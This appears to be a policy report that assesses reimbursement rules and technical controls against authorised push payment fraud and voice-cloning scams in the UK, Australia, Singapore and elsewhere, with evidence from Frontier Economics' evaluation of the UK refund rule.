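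| US, Regulation E and Zelle's rules | No | If the fraudster made the transfer; otherwise sometimes through Zelle | Usually for online transfers; other law covers wires |
| Australia, main duties from March 2027 | Only if a company failed in its duties | Only if a company failed in its duties | Mainly under the ePayments Code |
| Singapore, in force since December 2024 | No | Only after a fake website and a breach of duty | Under separate guidelines |

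### Should payment firms pay?

The main argument for making payment firms pay is that they can prevent losses their customers cannot. The Payment Systems Regulator said in *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) that it wanted firms to take responsibility at the moment of payment, and that it expected the cost of refunds to make them invest in prevention. The father may receive one such call in his life, while his bank sees thousands of frauds. Both his bank and the receiving bank can spot warning signs without hearing the voice. His bank can notice that he has never sent more than £2,000 to a new recipient, and hold the payment. The receiving bank can notice that a month-old account has received £100,000 and is about to send it on.

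Firms that receive the payments need to change the most. Some large banks had already refunded many of their own customers under a voluntary code, but Frontier Economics found that sharing the cost of refunds gave every firm a new reason to stop fraudsters from using its accounts.

An equal split weakens each bank's incentive to prevent fraud, however, because the bank saves only half of any loss it prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank could stop £100,000 of fraud a year with a check that costs £60,000 a year. If it bore the whole loss, it would buy the check. If it bore half, it would save only £50,000 and might not, even though the check would save the two banks money overall. Putting the whole loss on the sending bank would solve that problem, but would leave the receiving bank with little reason to vet the people who open its accounts.

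By spreading a loss across a firm's customers, refunds can also keep it from ruining one household. Careful customers then bear part of the loss through higher charges or worse service, which would be hard to justify if refunds made other people careless.

So far there is little sign that the prospect of a refund makes people less careful. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3 per cent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. The rejection rate is weak evidence by itself, because firms can't refuse a claim for ordinary carelessness. A better reason for doubt is that only 24 per cent of consumers know about the policy, according to Frontier Economics, and the rest can't be relying on it. The worry also seems least plausible when the cloned voice is a relative's. A father who thinks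 his daughter is in a cell is not weighing up his chance of a refund, though someone tempted by a risky investment might be.

False claims are a more awkward problem, because a customer could send money to an accomplice, blame a cloned voice and ask for it back. The bank would usually have no recording of the supposed call, and a £100 excess would not deter someone hoping for £85,000. The UK rules exclude customers who are party to the fraud, and let a firm with evidence of this pause the reimbursement deadline while it questions the receiving firm or the police. The receiving firm can be especially helpful because it knows who opened the account and where the money went next. But the 35-day limit for resolving a claim can expire before the police answer, and the Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on claims that firms cannot resolve in that time. The regulator's published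 summary gives the share of claims refused for lack of care but not the share that firms suspected were false, so outsiders cannot judge how common the problem is.

Small payment firms also feared that a few large refunds could bankrupt them. In 2023 the regulator replied that they could reduce their liability by improving their controls, and set the cap at £415,000. Nine months later it cut the cap to £85,000, partly because of the risk to firms' solvency. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) records that 120 of the 147 responses to its consultation favoured keeping the higher figure, although 100 of the 147 came from individual consumers. The regulator calculated that the lower cap would still cover 99.8 per cent of cases in full, but it would not fully cover the father's loss.

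The regulator chose £85,000 partly because consumers already knew it as the amount of a deposit the UK protects if a bank fails. The deposit limit rose to £120,000 in December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025). The cap on fraud refunds does not follow it automatically and was still £85,000 in July 2026. If the cap also rose to £120,000, the father would get back everything but the excess.

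Banks object most strongly that other companies don't share the cost of refunds. UK Finance (2026) argues that most scams start online or through telecoms channels, yet only the banking sector reimburses victims. UK Finance is the banks' trade body and has an obvious interest in sharing the bill, but its argument is especially strong for cloned voices. The telephone company, which owes the victim no refund in the UK, carried the call and may have been able to see that the number was false, while the bank saw only the transfer.

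The case for charging telephone companies is weaker when the call displays a genuine number, because the company cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one. A duty tied to a specific failure, such as accepting a spoofed number, suits them better than an automatic half share of the loss. Australia has come closest to this. From March 2027, a telephone company there that fails to take reasonable steps against scam calls could have to compensate the victim. The EU would place duties on telephone companies without making them share the cost of refunds under Article 59.

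The UK's Payment Systems Regulator agrees that technology and telecoms companies must play their part, but so far it plans only to publish a report on the platforms and services that fraudsters use most, and to consult on collecting such data every year. It expects to decide on changes to the refund rules in May 2027 and to bring them in within six months. The Financial Conduct Authority may be in charge by then, because a bill introduced in May 2026 would transfer the Payment Systems Regulator's functions to it.

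## Did mandatory reimbursement reduce fraud in the UK?

Mandatory reimbursement probably reduced fraud modestly, and only for the payments the rule covers. The best evidence is an evaluation that Frontier Economics published in July 2026 for the Payment Systems Regulator. It found that losses to APP fraud were about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The difference is £73 million a year, or about 6 per cent of the £1.28 billion that criminals took through all payment fraud in 2025. The evaluation covers every kind of APP fraud, from fake shops to fake relatives, and does not measure voice-cloning fraud separately.

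### How Frontier measured the change

The regulator legally required 23 payment firms to supply monthly data. Frontier used the data from 19 of them, which together handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments, to estimate the trend in losses, and scaled the result up to the whole market. It also received 15 survey replies and held 25 interviews with payment firms, consumer groups, trade bodies and sellers of anti-fraud technology.

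Frontier assigned each scam to the month in which the victim paid. Many victims of recent scams had not yet noticed them, so it counted a loss only if the victim reported it within six months. This captured 80 per cent of the known losses from April to December 2023, but it left out many investment scams, which take longer to come to light. Victims of scams in September 2025 had only about three months to report them before firms began supplying the data in December, so the figures may understate losses in the last few months.

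The comparison is between April to December 2023, before the final rules came out, and October 2024 to September 2025, the rule's first year. Frontier treated the nine months in between as a transition, because firms were already preparing. Losses peak every summer, and the four months from June to September make up almost half of the first period but only a third of the second. Simple averages would therefore have exaggerated the fall, so Frontier used a regression:

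*V* = *a* + *bT* + *cP* + (a separate term for each of June, July, August and September) + *e*

Here *V* is the month's losses, *T* is 1 in the transition months and 0 otherwise, *P* is 1 from October 2024 and 0 before, and *e* is the part of losses the other terms don't explain. The key coefficient is *c*, the average difference in losses between a month under the rule and a similar month in 2023. Frontier estimated *c* at minus £6.1 million, or a fall of £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices about the transition and seasonal terms give annual falls of between £66 million and £92 million.

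Losses fell more as a share of the money people sent, from £181 to £116 in every £1 million, because people were sending more. The number of scam payments fell less steadily, from an average of 39,600 a month in the 2023 period to 34,700 under the rule, and it reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of that increase came from purchase scams, in which the victim pays, usually a small sum, for goods that never arrive.

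### What the fall was worth

Frontier estimated that firms' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud, with the rest for handling claims and reporting. The total amount firms spend on refunds did not change. They now refund 65 per cent of confirmed losses instead of 54 per cent, which would have cost them another £39 million a year at 2023 levels of fraud. But they also save about £39 million a year in refunds because £73 million of fraud no longer happens. Subtracting firms' other costs from the £73 million leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million a year.

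Two further assumptions together nearly eliminate that gain. If scams that take longer to report fell at the same rate as the others, the benefit grows by £18 million. If the rule caused the entire rise in scam payments sent abroad, which the rule does not cover, the benefit shrinks by £39 million. Together, these adjustments put the result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still expects a net benefit, because it thinks fraud would otherwise have grown and because it did not assign a monetary value to the distress victims were spared.

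Some firms bore more of the cost than others. Refunds rose by more than 0.5 per cent of revenue at three firms, and by 2.6 per cent at one of them. Frontier found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, as small firms had feared, but it had only a year of data.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The evaluation's regression shows that losses were lower after October 2024, but it can't prove that mandatory reimbursement was the reason, because the rule applied to every firm at once. That left no unaffected firms to compare against, and Frontier judged other countries too different to use instead.

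Other changes may also have affected fraud. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule took effect, a new law let firms hold suspicious payments for longer. More firms also began checking payees' names in late 2023 and late 2024, although the largest banking groups, which handle about 90 per cent of transactions, had started in 2020. Meanwhile, BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reported in a foreword to UK Finance's annual report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62 per cent in 2025. If attempts rose that much, keeping losses level would have been an achievement.

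The differences between firms are the best evidence that the rule mattered. Before October 2024, a firm whose account received stolen money generally paid none of the refund, and the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much stolen money as the best, relative to the payments they handled. The rule made receiving firms pay half of each refund, so the worst firms faced the largest bills. The table shows how much each group then cut its fraud rate.

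| Firms, ranked by fraud rate in 2023 | Change in rate of fraud received | Change in rate of fraud sent |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest rates | Down 52% to 94% | Down 43% to 88% |
| Five with the lowest rates | Down by up to 23%, with no fall at some | Between down 36% and up 64% |

A general cause, such as better policing, would not obviously have helped most at the firms that stood to lose the most. But firms with extreme figures in one period often have more typical ones in the next, whatever they do, and firms with weak controls had the most room to improve. Chance alone is unlikely to explain falls as large as 94 per cent, but it may explain part of the pattern.

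The interviews support the same reading. One firm outside the old voluntary refund code told Frontier Economics that its losses could have risen to £15 million or £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm began holding risky payments for investigation and monitoring incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half the forecast. A large bank that had signed the code said the rule had not changed its plans for outgoing payments, but the equal split had strengthened the case for spending on incoming ones. Firms may give self-serving accounts to their regulator's consultants, but these two accounts differ as we would expect from the firms' incentives.

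The Payment Systems Regulator announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". Its consultants, Frontier, concluded only that the rule drove the fall "at least partially". Ramsey also claims more than Frontier did, in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, an article for Which?, which campaigned for the rule.

### Why UK Finance reported a rise

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19 per cent, from £484 million in 2024 to £576 million in 2025. This appears to contradict the evaluation, mainly because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays. If someone put money into a fake investment in June 2024 and discovered the fraud in late 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025 or 2026, although the payment came before the rule. Refundee, a company that pursues claims for victims, gave Frontier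 evidence that victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams.

UK Finance's total also includes payments by businesses and payments abroad, but its figure for consumers' domestic Faster Payments rose by a similar 20 per cent, so the wider coverage does not explain the gap.

On the day the evaluation came out, UK Finance objected that payment dates alone give an incomplete picture, noting that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. The objection is fair, but the payment date is still the better guide to whether fraud changed when the rule began. The £73 million is best read as an estimate for scams that victims discover fairly quickly.

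Frontier also checked whether the two sets of records agree. Counted by date of claim, losses in its own data were 20 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, leaving out investment scams, rose by 21 per cent. The match is reassuring about the data, but the rise is hard to explain because it remains without investment scams, which take the longest to report. Part of the rise depends on Frontier's assumption that figures for October to December 2025, which it did not have, matched those for the previous three months. The rest may come from other scams that take time to discover, or from growth during 2025 that the whole-year average hides.

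APP losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Old investment scams can still explain some of the increase, since a claim made 18 months after the payment would involve money sent at about the time the rule began. That explanation will weaken as newer figures come out. If the rule cut investment scams too, UK Finance's totals for them should start to fall by 2027, unless victims are paying through channels the rule does not cover.

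The Payment Systems Regulator publishes a third count on a dashboard, which it last updated on 30 July 2026. The dashboard leaves out payments made before 7 October 2024, so it can't show whether fraud has fallen since 2023. According to the dashboard, customers made about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, of which 301,500 qualified for a refund. Firms returned £316 million (by coincidence the same figure as UK Finance's half-year losses), or 88 per cent of the money lost in qualifying claims. They closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days.

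In the first quarter of 2026 firms refunded £72.6 million, the most in any quarter, although they closed 6 per cent fewer qualifying claims than in the third quarter of 2025, so the average refund has risen. The 88 per cent refund rate is higher than Frontier's 65 per cent because Frontier divides refunds by all confirmed scam losses, including some that the rule excludes. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, partly because firms record claims differently.

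### Scams the rule does not cover

Fraudsters may have responded by steering victims towards payments that carry no right to a refund. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought this had happened to some extent, and several kinds of fraud that the rule doesn't cover grew.

| Fraud outside the rule | 2023 | 2025 | Included in the data behind the £73 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' APP payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million | No |
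| APP payments to crypto exchanges | About £59 million | About £153 million | At most firms |
| APP payments between accounts at the same firm | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases | No |
| Unauthorised fraud | £709 million | £703 million | No |

Payments abroad grew by £39 million and payments to crypto exchanges by £94 million. Subtracting this £133 million from the £73 million fall would count some of the growth twice, because most firms included payments to crypto exchanges in the data they gave Frontier. The fall is therefore already net of much of the crypto growth, and scams that the rule covers may have fallen by more than £73 million. Some firms left crypto payments out, however, and Frontier could not measure the overlap.

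The timing also suggests that the rule did not cause all the crypto losses. They had been rising since spring 2023, before the regulator settled the rule's final terms, and fell slightly in value once the rule took effect. The estimates are also rough, because Frontier scaled them up from 13 firms that handle just over half of Faster Payments.

Payments abroad are stronger evidence of displacement. Losses on them were roughly flat from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled as British firms tightened their checks on accounts receiving money. Some of that £39 million rise would probably have happened anyway, so it is better treated as the most that the rule could have displaced abroad, and it is little more than half of the £73 million fall at home. The two figures also cover different periods, because the £39 million comes from UK Finance's records, which count claims when firms close them.

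Displacement of fraud to overseas payments matters particularly to victims of voice-cloning scams, because a caller posing as a relative in trouble on holiday has an obvious reason to ask for money to be sent abroad.

### Careless customers and false claims

Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. In the first year, firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value and 4 per cent by number because customers had not met the rule's standard of caution. The share by number was 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the dashboard. These averages reflect firms' decisions more than customers' behaviour: one firm rejected 28 per cent of its claims by value on this ground, while most larger firms rejected less than 1 per cent or none. One bank had rejected nobody because it thought the test for gross negligence was too hard to meet.

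Repeat claims are a better test, because people who have already been refunded know that the system works. In the regulator's January 2025 survey, 53 per cent of people who had previously been refunded were confident of getting their money back again, compared with 25 per cent of people who had never been victims. The share of claims from repeat claimants was already rising before the rule and has not risen faster since. Some payment firms still suspect that buyers have stopped checking sellers when making small online purchases. Purchase scams have increased, which fits that suspicion but could also be explained by an increase in fake sellers.

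Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value, and 0.2 per cent by number, because they concluded that the customer was lying. They suspect more false claims than they can prove. Among 18 firms that answered a survey by the regulators, suspected false claims rose from an average of 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it, and their value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The whole increase came from medium and large firms that had not signed the voluntary code. These firms had previously refunded little, so the rise is consistent with some people lying once they could profit from it. The increase is still small compared with the £73 million.

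### Impersonation scams

Impersonation scams are the category in the UK figures closest to fraud with cloned voices. They fell under both methods of counting, so the dispute over dates does not change the direction of the trend. By payment date, Frontier found a clear decline since April 2023, although it could not apply the six-month limit to each type of scam, so the latest months look too low. By the date firms closed the claim, losses fell by 12 per cent in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Investment scams rose by 40 per cent in the same year.

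UK Finance also reported record low losses in 2025 for CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a company's boss to obtain a payment. Payment Expert (2026) reports that impersonation, CEO fraud and false invoices together fell from more than half of APP losses in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. Their share was therefore falling well before the reimbursement requirement, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. UK Finance (2025) attributed part of the fall in early 2025 to education campaigns.

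One bank's experience suggests a more specific cause. The bank told Frontier that in 2024 it added a call notice like Monzo's to its app and introduced new rules for spotting suspicious payments. Reports of fraudsters posing as the bank then fell by more than 70 per cent. The figure is the bank's own, and it doesn't show the effect of the notice alone because the bank made both changes at once. It is still the closest thing to a measured result for such notices.

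These figures don't show whether a fraudster used a cloned voice, or even whether they phoned the victim. UK Finance estimates that 17 per cent of APP cases begin through telecoms, which includes text messages. A rise in scams using a relative's cloned voice could be hidden by a larger fall in scams by people posing as bank staff. Still, the decline makes it unlikely that voice cloning caused a large rise in successful impersonation scams in the UK, at least up to the end of 2025.

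The closest category for calls that use a customer's cloned voice to deceive the bank is unauthorised remote banking fraud, which includes telephone banking. Losses in that category fell from £152 million in 2023 to £104 million in 2025.

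## Which combination of controls limits synthetic voice fraud?

The UK's refund rule reduced fraud mainly by making payment firms tighten their checks on payments and accounts. Those checks work no matter who is speaking, whereas most other controls apply to the call itself. The table shows how six controls perform in the four situations in which a cloned voice is useful. "Acts" means the control can stop the usual form of the fraud if people use it. "A little" means it stops only some versions or makes the fraud harder.

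| The caller poses as | Signed caller ID | Detector | Voice biometrics | Second channel | Payment checks | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative or official, to a consumer | A little | A little | Nothing | Acts | Acts | A little |
| Bank staff, to a customer | Acts | Nothing | Nothing | Acts | Acts | A little |
| A customer, to a bank | A little | A little | A little | Acts | Acts | A little |
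| A manager or adviser, to an employee | A little | A little | Nothing | Acts | A little | Nothing |

Signed caller ID helps most against callers posing as bank staff, who often rely on displaying the bank's number. Even then, the signature has to arrive intact, and about half of American calls still arrive without a usable one. It helps less against someone posing as a relative, who can claim to be on a borrowed phone, or as a manager, who can call on WhatsApp.

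A clone detector can't stop fraudsters who pose as bank staff, because they can make the call in their own voice. In the other situations it may catch some clones, but it misses many from new generators, and most of its alarms are false unless a bank screens only risky calls. Voice biometrics still stops fraudsters who don't use a clone, but it needs a stored recording of the person, which a bank may have but a parent's phone does not.

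Confirming a request through a second channel helps in every row of the table because the fraudster would have to take over a phone, an app or a staff directory as well as imitate a voice, though frightened people skip this step. Payment checks can work even when the victim suspects nothing, but they help companies less, since a large transfer to a new recipient abroad may be ordinary business for them.

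Liability limits fraud only indirectly, by giving a firm a reason to run the other controls, and only where the law makes that firm pay. The UK rule excludes all but the smallest businesses, and the EU's planned refund right covers only consumers.

### Checks at the moment of payment

A payee-name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. If a caller using a clone of a daughter's voice asks her mother to pay into "my new account", the check will warn the mother when she types her daughter's name, because the account is in someone else's name. The check doesn't help if the caller gives the account holder's real name and says that this person is a lawyer.

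The effect of name checks is hard to measure. The largest British banks introduced them in 2020, so Frontier Economics thinks much of the benefit came before its data begin. In Australia, 82 per cent of customer-owned banks had the check by the end of 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). The check should work best against payment redirection, in which false bank details divert money meant for a genuine recipient. Australian losses to payment redirection rose by 9 per cent in 2025, to A$166.8 million, but banks were still introducing the check during the year. One Australian bank, Bankwest, had 43 per cent lower scam losses in the 2026 financial year, according to Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money*, but the effect of name checks has not been separated from that of the bank's other measures.

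A payment hold gives the bank time to speak to the customer before the money leaves. British firms told Frontier Economics that they had moved from fixed thresholds towards judging each payment by the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk. In serious cases, specialist staff talk to the customer to interrupt the fraudster's influence, which firms call "breaking the spell". Vixio's *The Emerging Global Regulatory Framework for Fraud* suggests a cheaper prompt, in which a banking app could detect that a customer is paying during a phone call and tell them that the bank has not contacted them.

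Firms introduced holds alongside other measures, so no published figure shows the effect of holds alone. The closest figure comes from Singapore, where the police and their partners intervened while victims were still being deceived. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) estimates that this prevented at least S$127.1 million of losses in six months, compared with S$410.6 million that victims lost. The estimate assumes that the victims would otherwise have sent the money.

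Payment limits cap how much can leave an account in a given time, and cooling-off periods make a customer wait before using a new limit or paying a new recipient. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), which argues for stronger rules, describes a couple in their eighties on an Australian farm who rang a number in a false Microsoft warning and let scammers install remote-access software. Over 48 hours the scammers made more than 100 transactions and took about A$100,000. The couple's bank did not step in until a receiving bank alerted it, and it recovered only A$11.20. A limit on the daily total would have prevented much of the loss without anyone having to judge a voice.

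The evidence that transaction limits are aimed at the right places is stronger than the evidence that they reduce losses. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, capped cash transactions at cryptocurrency ATMs at A$5,000. It estimated that 85 per cent of the heaviest users were either coerced by scammers or moving criminals' money. Police in Tasmania found that the 15 largest users there were all scam victims. The National Anti-Scam Centre reports that the machines' operators now step in earlier, but gives no figures for losses before and after the cap.

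Banks can also screen the account that receives the money. Fraudsters need accounts in other people's names, known as mule accounts, and one that suddenly receives large sums looks unusual whatever the victim was told. The British firms that received stolen money at the highest rates cut those rates by more than half around the time they became liable for refunds. Screening has to work before the money moves on, because sending firms later recovered only 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims.

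Sharing information strengthens the screening. In a trial described by the Singapore Police Force, police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For each account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more unreported account. Thailand's central bank says action against more than 2.8 million mule accounts was a key factor in a 3.3 billion baht fall in fraud losses, according to The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams*, but that is the bank's own explanation. British firms told Frontier Economics that real-time sharing remained difficult. Such sharing is worthwhile only once most firms take part, it costs small firms more relative to what they gain, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

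Fraudsters can avoid bank transfers. In Singapore, callers posing as officials have had victims hand over cash, gold, luxury watches, or bank cards and their PINs to a courier. A bank can then intervene only when the victim withdraws the money, if they withdraw any.

### Three calls

Two controls add most to each other when the fraudster has to defeat them separately.

Suppose a father gets a call in his daughter's voice saying that she has been arrested. In most cases, calling her saved number and having the bank hold his payment would together be enough to stop the fraud. He can find out whether the story is true by calling her, and the hold gives him time to do so and lets a bank employee ask him to call before releasing the money.

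In the earlier invented case, half the convinced listeners skip the call and 41 per cent of attempts succeed. If the bank holds 60 per cent of the payments that would have gone through without a call, and persuades 70 per cent of those customers to ring, the success rate falls to 24 per cent. A hold can still fail if the customer doesn't believe the bank, just as the New York customer didn't believe the teller's warning.

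Signed caller ID and a detector would have added little protection for the father. A caller who claims to have borrowed a phone can use a number with a valid signature, and a person who receives one cloned call in several years will have learned to ignore the detector's warnings by the time it comes.

When a caller claims to be a customer, the bank could send an approval request to the app on the real customer's phone and hold any large first payment to a new account. A caller with only a cloned voice could not approve the request. If the caller also tricked the customer into approving it, the hold would still give the bank time to ring the customer back.

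Voice biometrics and a synthetic speech detector are a weak combination, because a clone good enough to pass one is likely to do well on the other. Signed caller ID would add more protection than either, because cloning a customer's voice doesn't help an attacker take over their number.

Against someone impersonating a chief executive, the right combination of controls is a call to the number in the staff directory and a payment system that requires a second person's approval under a written rule. Either control could have stopped the payments at Fideuram.

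Signed caller ID would not have helped in that case, because the fraud began with a WhatsApp message. A payee-name check would probably have found a match, because the fraudsters' emails named the companies to pay. No refund rule would have covered the loss.

### Delays and exclusion

Holding suspicious payments delays some genuine ones. Let *p* be the chance that a suspicious payment is fraudulent, *d* the chance that a hold stops the fraud, *L* the amount at stake, and *c* the cost of delaying a genuine payment. A hold is worth making if *pdL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If a hold stops half of frauds and delaying a genuine payment costs £10, a bank should hold a £5,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 250, but a £100 payment only when it is above 1 in 6. Holds therefore suit large transfers and do little about strings of small ones, such as the gift cards that the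 student bought for a false police officer.

A delay can cost someone completing a house purchase much more than £10, and the bank doesn't bear most of that cost. A bank that must refund fraud will count *L* in full but may give too little weight to *c*, so strict liability can lead to too many holds.

So far the effect in the UK seems modest. Frontier Economics found more friction, mainly for cryptocurrency and international payments, suspected mule accounts and customers who might be vulnerable, but the number of Faster Payments kept growing. One provider's figures suggested that extra approval screens put some people off paying through Open Banking apps, though its overall completion rate was broadly stable. These averages reveal little about how long the worst-affected customers waited.

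People without smartphones gain least from call notices, approval requests and passkeys. Many of them are likely to be older, and in Singapore elderly victims had the highest average loss of any age group in the first half of 2026, at S$42,347 each. Some controls work on any phone, such as Singapore's 1799 scam helpline and the single recognisable prefix for official calls that its police plan to pilot. A prefix helps only if telephone companies stop other callers from displaying it.

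People who use a speech synthesiser can fail a voice check or set off a detector every time they call. A payment hold can also exclude them if the bank releases the money only after a spoken conversation. Banks can avoid this by letting customers confirm by text, in the app or at a branch.

Account screening can also harm innocent people. Some people who moved money through cryptocurrency ATMs in Australia were being pressured by scammers, and a bank that sees only the transactions may close the account of someone who needs help. Singapore goes further by restricting services for people on a list, including the use of the national digital identity to open bank accounts and get mobile lines. Someone wrongly listed could lose access to many everyday services. CGAP, a financial inclusion research body, argues that authorities must choose consciously between protection, privacy and inclusion.

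### Losses in Australia and Singapore

Australia and Singapore both place duties on banks, telephone companies and online platforms. Reported losses in both countries have fallen from their peaks, but neither country's record shows that the shared duties caused the fall.

Australians reported scam losses of A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. Losses rose 7.8 per cent to A$2.18 billion in 2025, still 29.7 per cent below the 2022 peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* from the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator.

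In the first half of 2026, the two main public reporting services recorded A$554.1 million in losses. According to Information Age, losses rose 1 per cent from the previous period while the number of reports fell 11 per cent. This half-year figure can't be compared with the annual totals, which also include reports to banks and other bodies.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework cannot explain the fall since 2022, because most of its duties have yet to start. Earlier measures may have helped. Australian phone companies say they have blocked more than 2.8 billion scam calls since an industry code began in 2020, and reports of phone scams to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, were 73.7 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2021. Total scam losses were still higher in 2025 than the A$1.8 billion lost in 2021. Phone scams may have declined while other scams grew, or people may have reported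 less. Scamwatch received a fifth fewer reports in total in 2025 than in 2024.

Singapore's improvement is more consistent. Losses fell by 17.9 per cent in 2025, to S$913.1 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. They fell by the same percentage again in the first half of 2026. The table shows the scam types closest to fraud with cloned voices, along with phishing, the only type for which Singapore's banks and telephone companies must share losses.

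| Singapore, first half of year | Cases, 2025 | Cases, 2026 | Losses, 2025 | Losses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers posing as a friend | 1,052 | 353 | S$3.0m | S$0.8m |
| Impersonating officials | 1,772 | 1,363 | S$132.9m | S$90.8m |
| Business email compromise | 156 | 262 | S$19.5m | S$57.3m |
| Phishing | 3,772 | 3,104 | S$30.0m | S$9.6m |
| All scams | 19,644 | 16,821 | S$500.2m | S$410.6m |

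Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49 per cent, so these figures show no sign of a surge in successful fraud using the cloned voices of friends and relatives. However, the police don't count cloned-voice scams separately. Business email compromise, which includes impersonating executives, almost tripled in value. This fits the table of controls, where companies gain least from measures designed for consumers, but a few very large cases could also explain it.

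Phishing losses fell by two-thirds, more than losses of any other type in the table except false friends. The duty to share losses may have contributed, but it had been in force throughout both periods. By mid-2026 Singapore had also limited each person to 10 postpaid SIM cards, cut off 47,500 mobile lines in six months, ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation, and introduced caning for scam offences. Its large banks were adding call notices to their apps. With so many changes at once, nobody can say which ones reduced losses.

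Both countries also revise their figures upwards, which makes the latest period look better than it was. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reports that Singapore first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised the figure to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases. Singapore later raised its figure for the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. Comparing the first published figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 gives a fall of 10 per cent instead of 17.9 per cent.

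The same thing happened in Australia. Money magazine's *Why smart people still fall for scams* (2026) compares A$157 million in losses reported to Scamwatch in the first half of 2026 with A$210 million a year earlier, a fall of a quarter. But in August 2025 the National Anti-Scam Centre (2025) put losses for the first half of 2025 at A$173.8 million, which makes the fall about 10 per cent.

The UK's 21 per cent fall in the losses its rule covers is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than these records. Frontier Economics adjusted the UK figure for late reports, but the Australian and Singaporean totals are unadjusted. A fair comparison of the three systems would need figures compiled in the same way, preferably with a separate count of scams that began with a call.

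### Who should have the duty?

Banks argue that they pay for fraud that started elsewhere. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) argues for clear responsibility across the whole digital system, and UK Finance wants telecoms and online companies to do much more. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank partly agree. Their non-binding guidance, set out in the World Bank's *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (2026), calls financial-sector measures "necessary but not sufficient" because fraud often starts on social media, shopping sites and telephone networks.

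The argument for making platforms pay is strongest for fraud in general. In Singapore, 89 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2026 began on an online platform and about 10 per cent with a phone call. Singapore has issued binding codes to platforms and proposes fines of up to S$10 million. In Australia, the industry body DIGI offered a voluntary code with 38 commitments while the government prepared mandatory ones. But platform rules do little about a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, where the telephone company is the only other business involved before the payment.

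Australian telephone companies cite the calls they block as evidence that they already do their part. Consumer groups want them to also warn customers about unverified calls from overseas and use a central list of numbers that no genuine caller uses. The groups object to the framework's reliance on "reasonable steps", which they think courts would take years to define. Consumer Action Law Centre and its allies ask for specific minimum standards and for automatic refunds of losses up to at least A$10,000, compared with the A$3,000 the government has proposed. They want the duties extended to dating apps, pension funds and non-bank payment firms, because scammers move to services the rules don't cover.

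Splitting a loss between industries is difficult in practice. In *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules*, Galvin and Kiley (2026) expect victims to ask their bank for compensation without identifying the platform or telephone company involved. The consumer groups propose making one firm, such as the bank, handle the whole complaint. The bank could then pay the victim and recover a share from any other company that had breached a specific duty.

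A call signature would help with this because it identifies the company that put the call onto the network. The exchange that Canada's major banks and telephone companies opened in October 2026 to share data on confirmed fraud would also help (Quintet, 2026, *Rogers, Bell and Telus Team Up With Canada's Banks to Fight Scams*). But if the fraudster used a cloned voice on a properly rented number, the telephone company may have broken no rule, and the bank and its customer would have to bear the loss between them.

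## How should an AI agent prove whom it acts for?

A caller with a synthetic voice may be honest. Ruth could ask an AI agent, a system that takes actions on her behalf, to call a restaurant and book a table. The restaurant would receive a genuine request in a computer-generated voice. Some people who have lost their speech also call with synthetic voices, while a fraudster can give a false name in their own voice. Checking whether a voice is human would therefore be the wrong test, even if a detector were always right.

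### What an AI caller must disclose

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire robocalls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). That law requires callers to get consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice, with some exemptions, and the FCC's rules require written consent for telemarketing. Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that the restrictions apply even when a live person controls the artificial voice, so they cover the live voice conversion that Brookman described.

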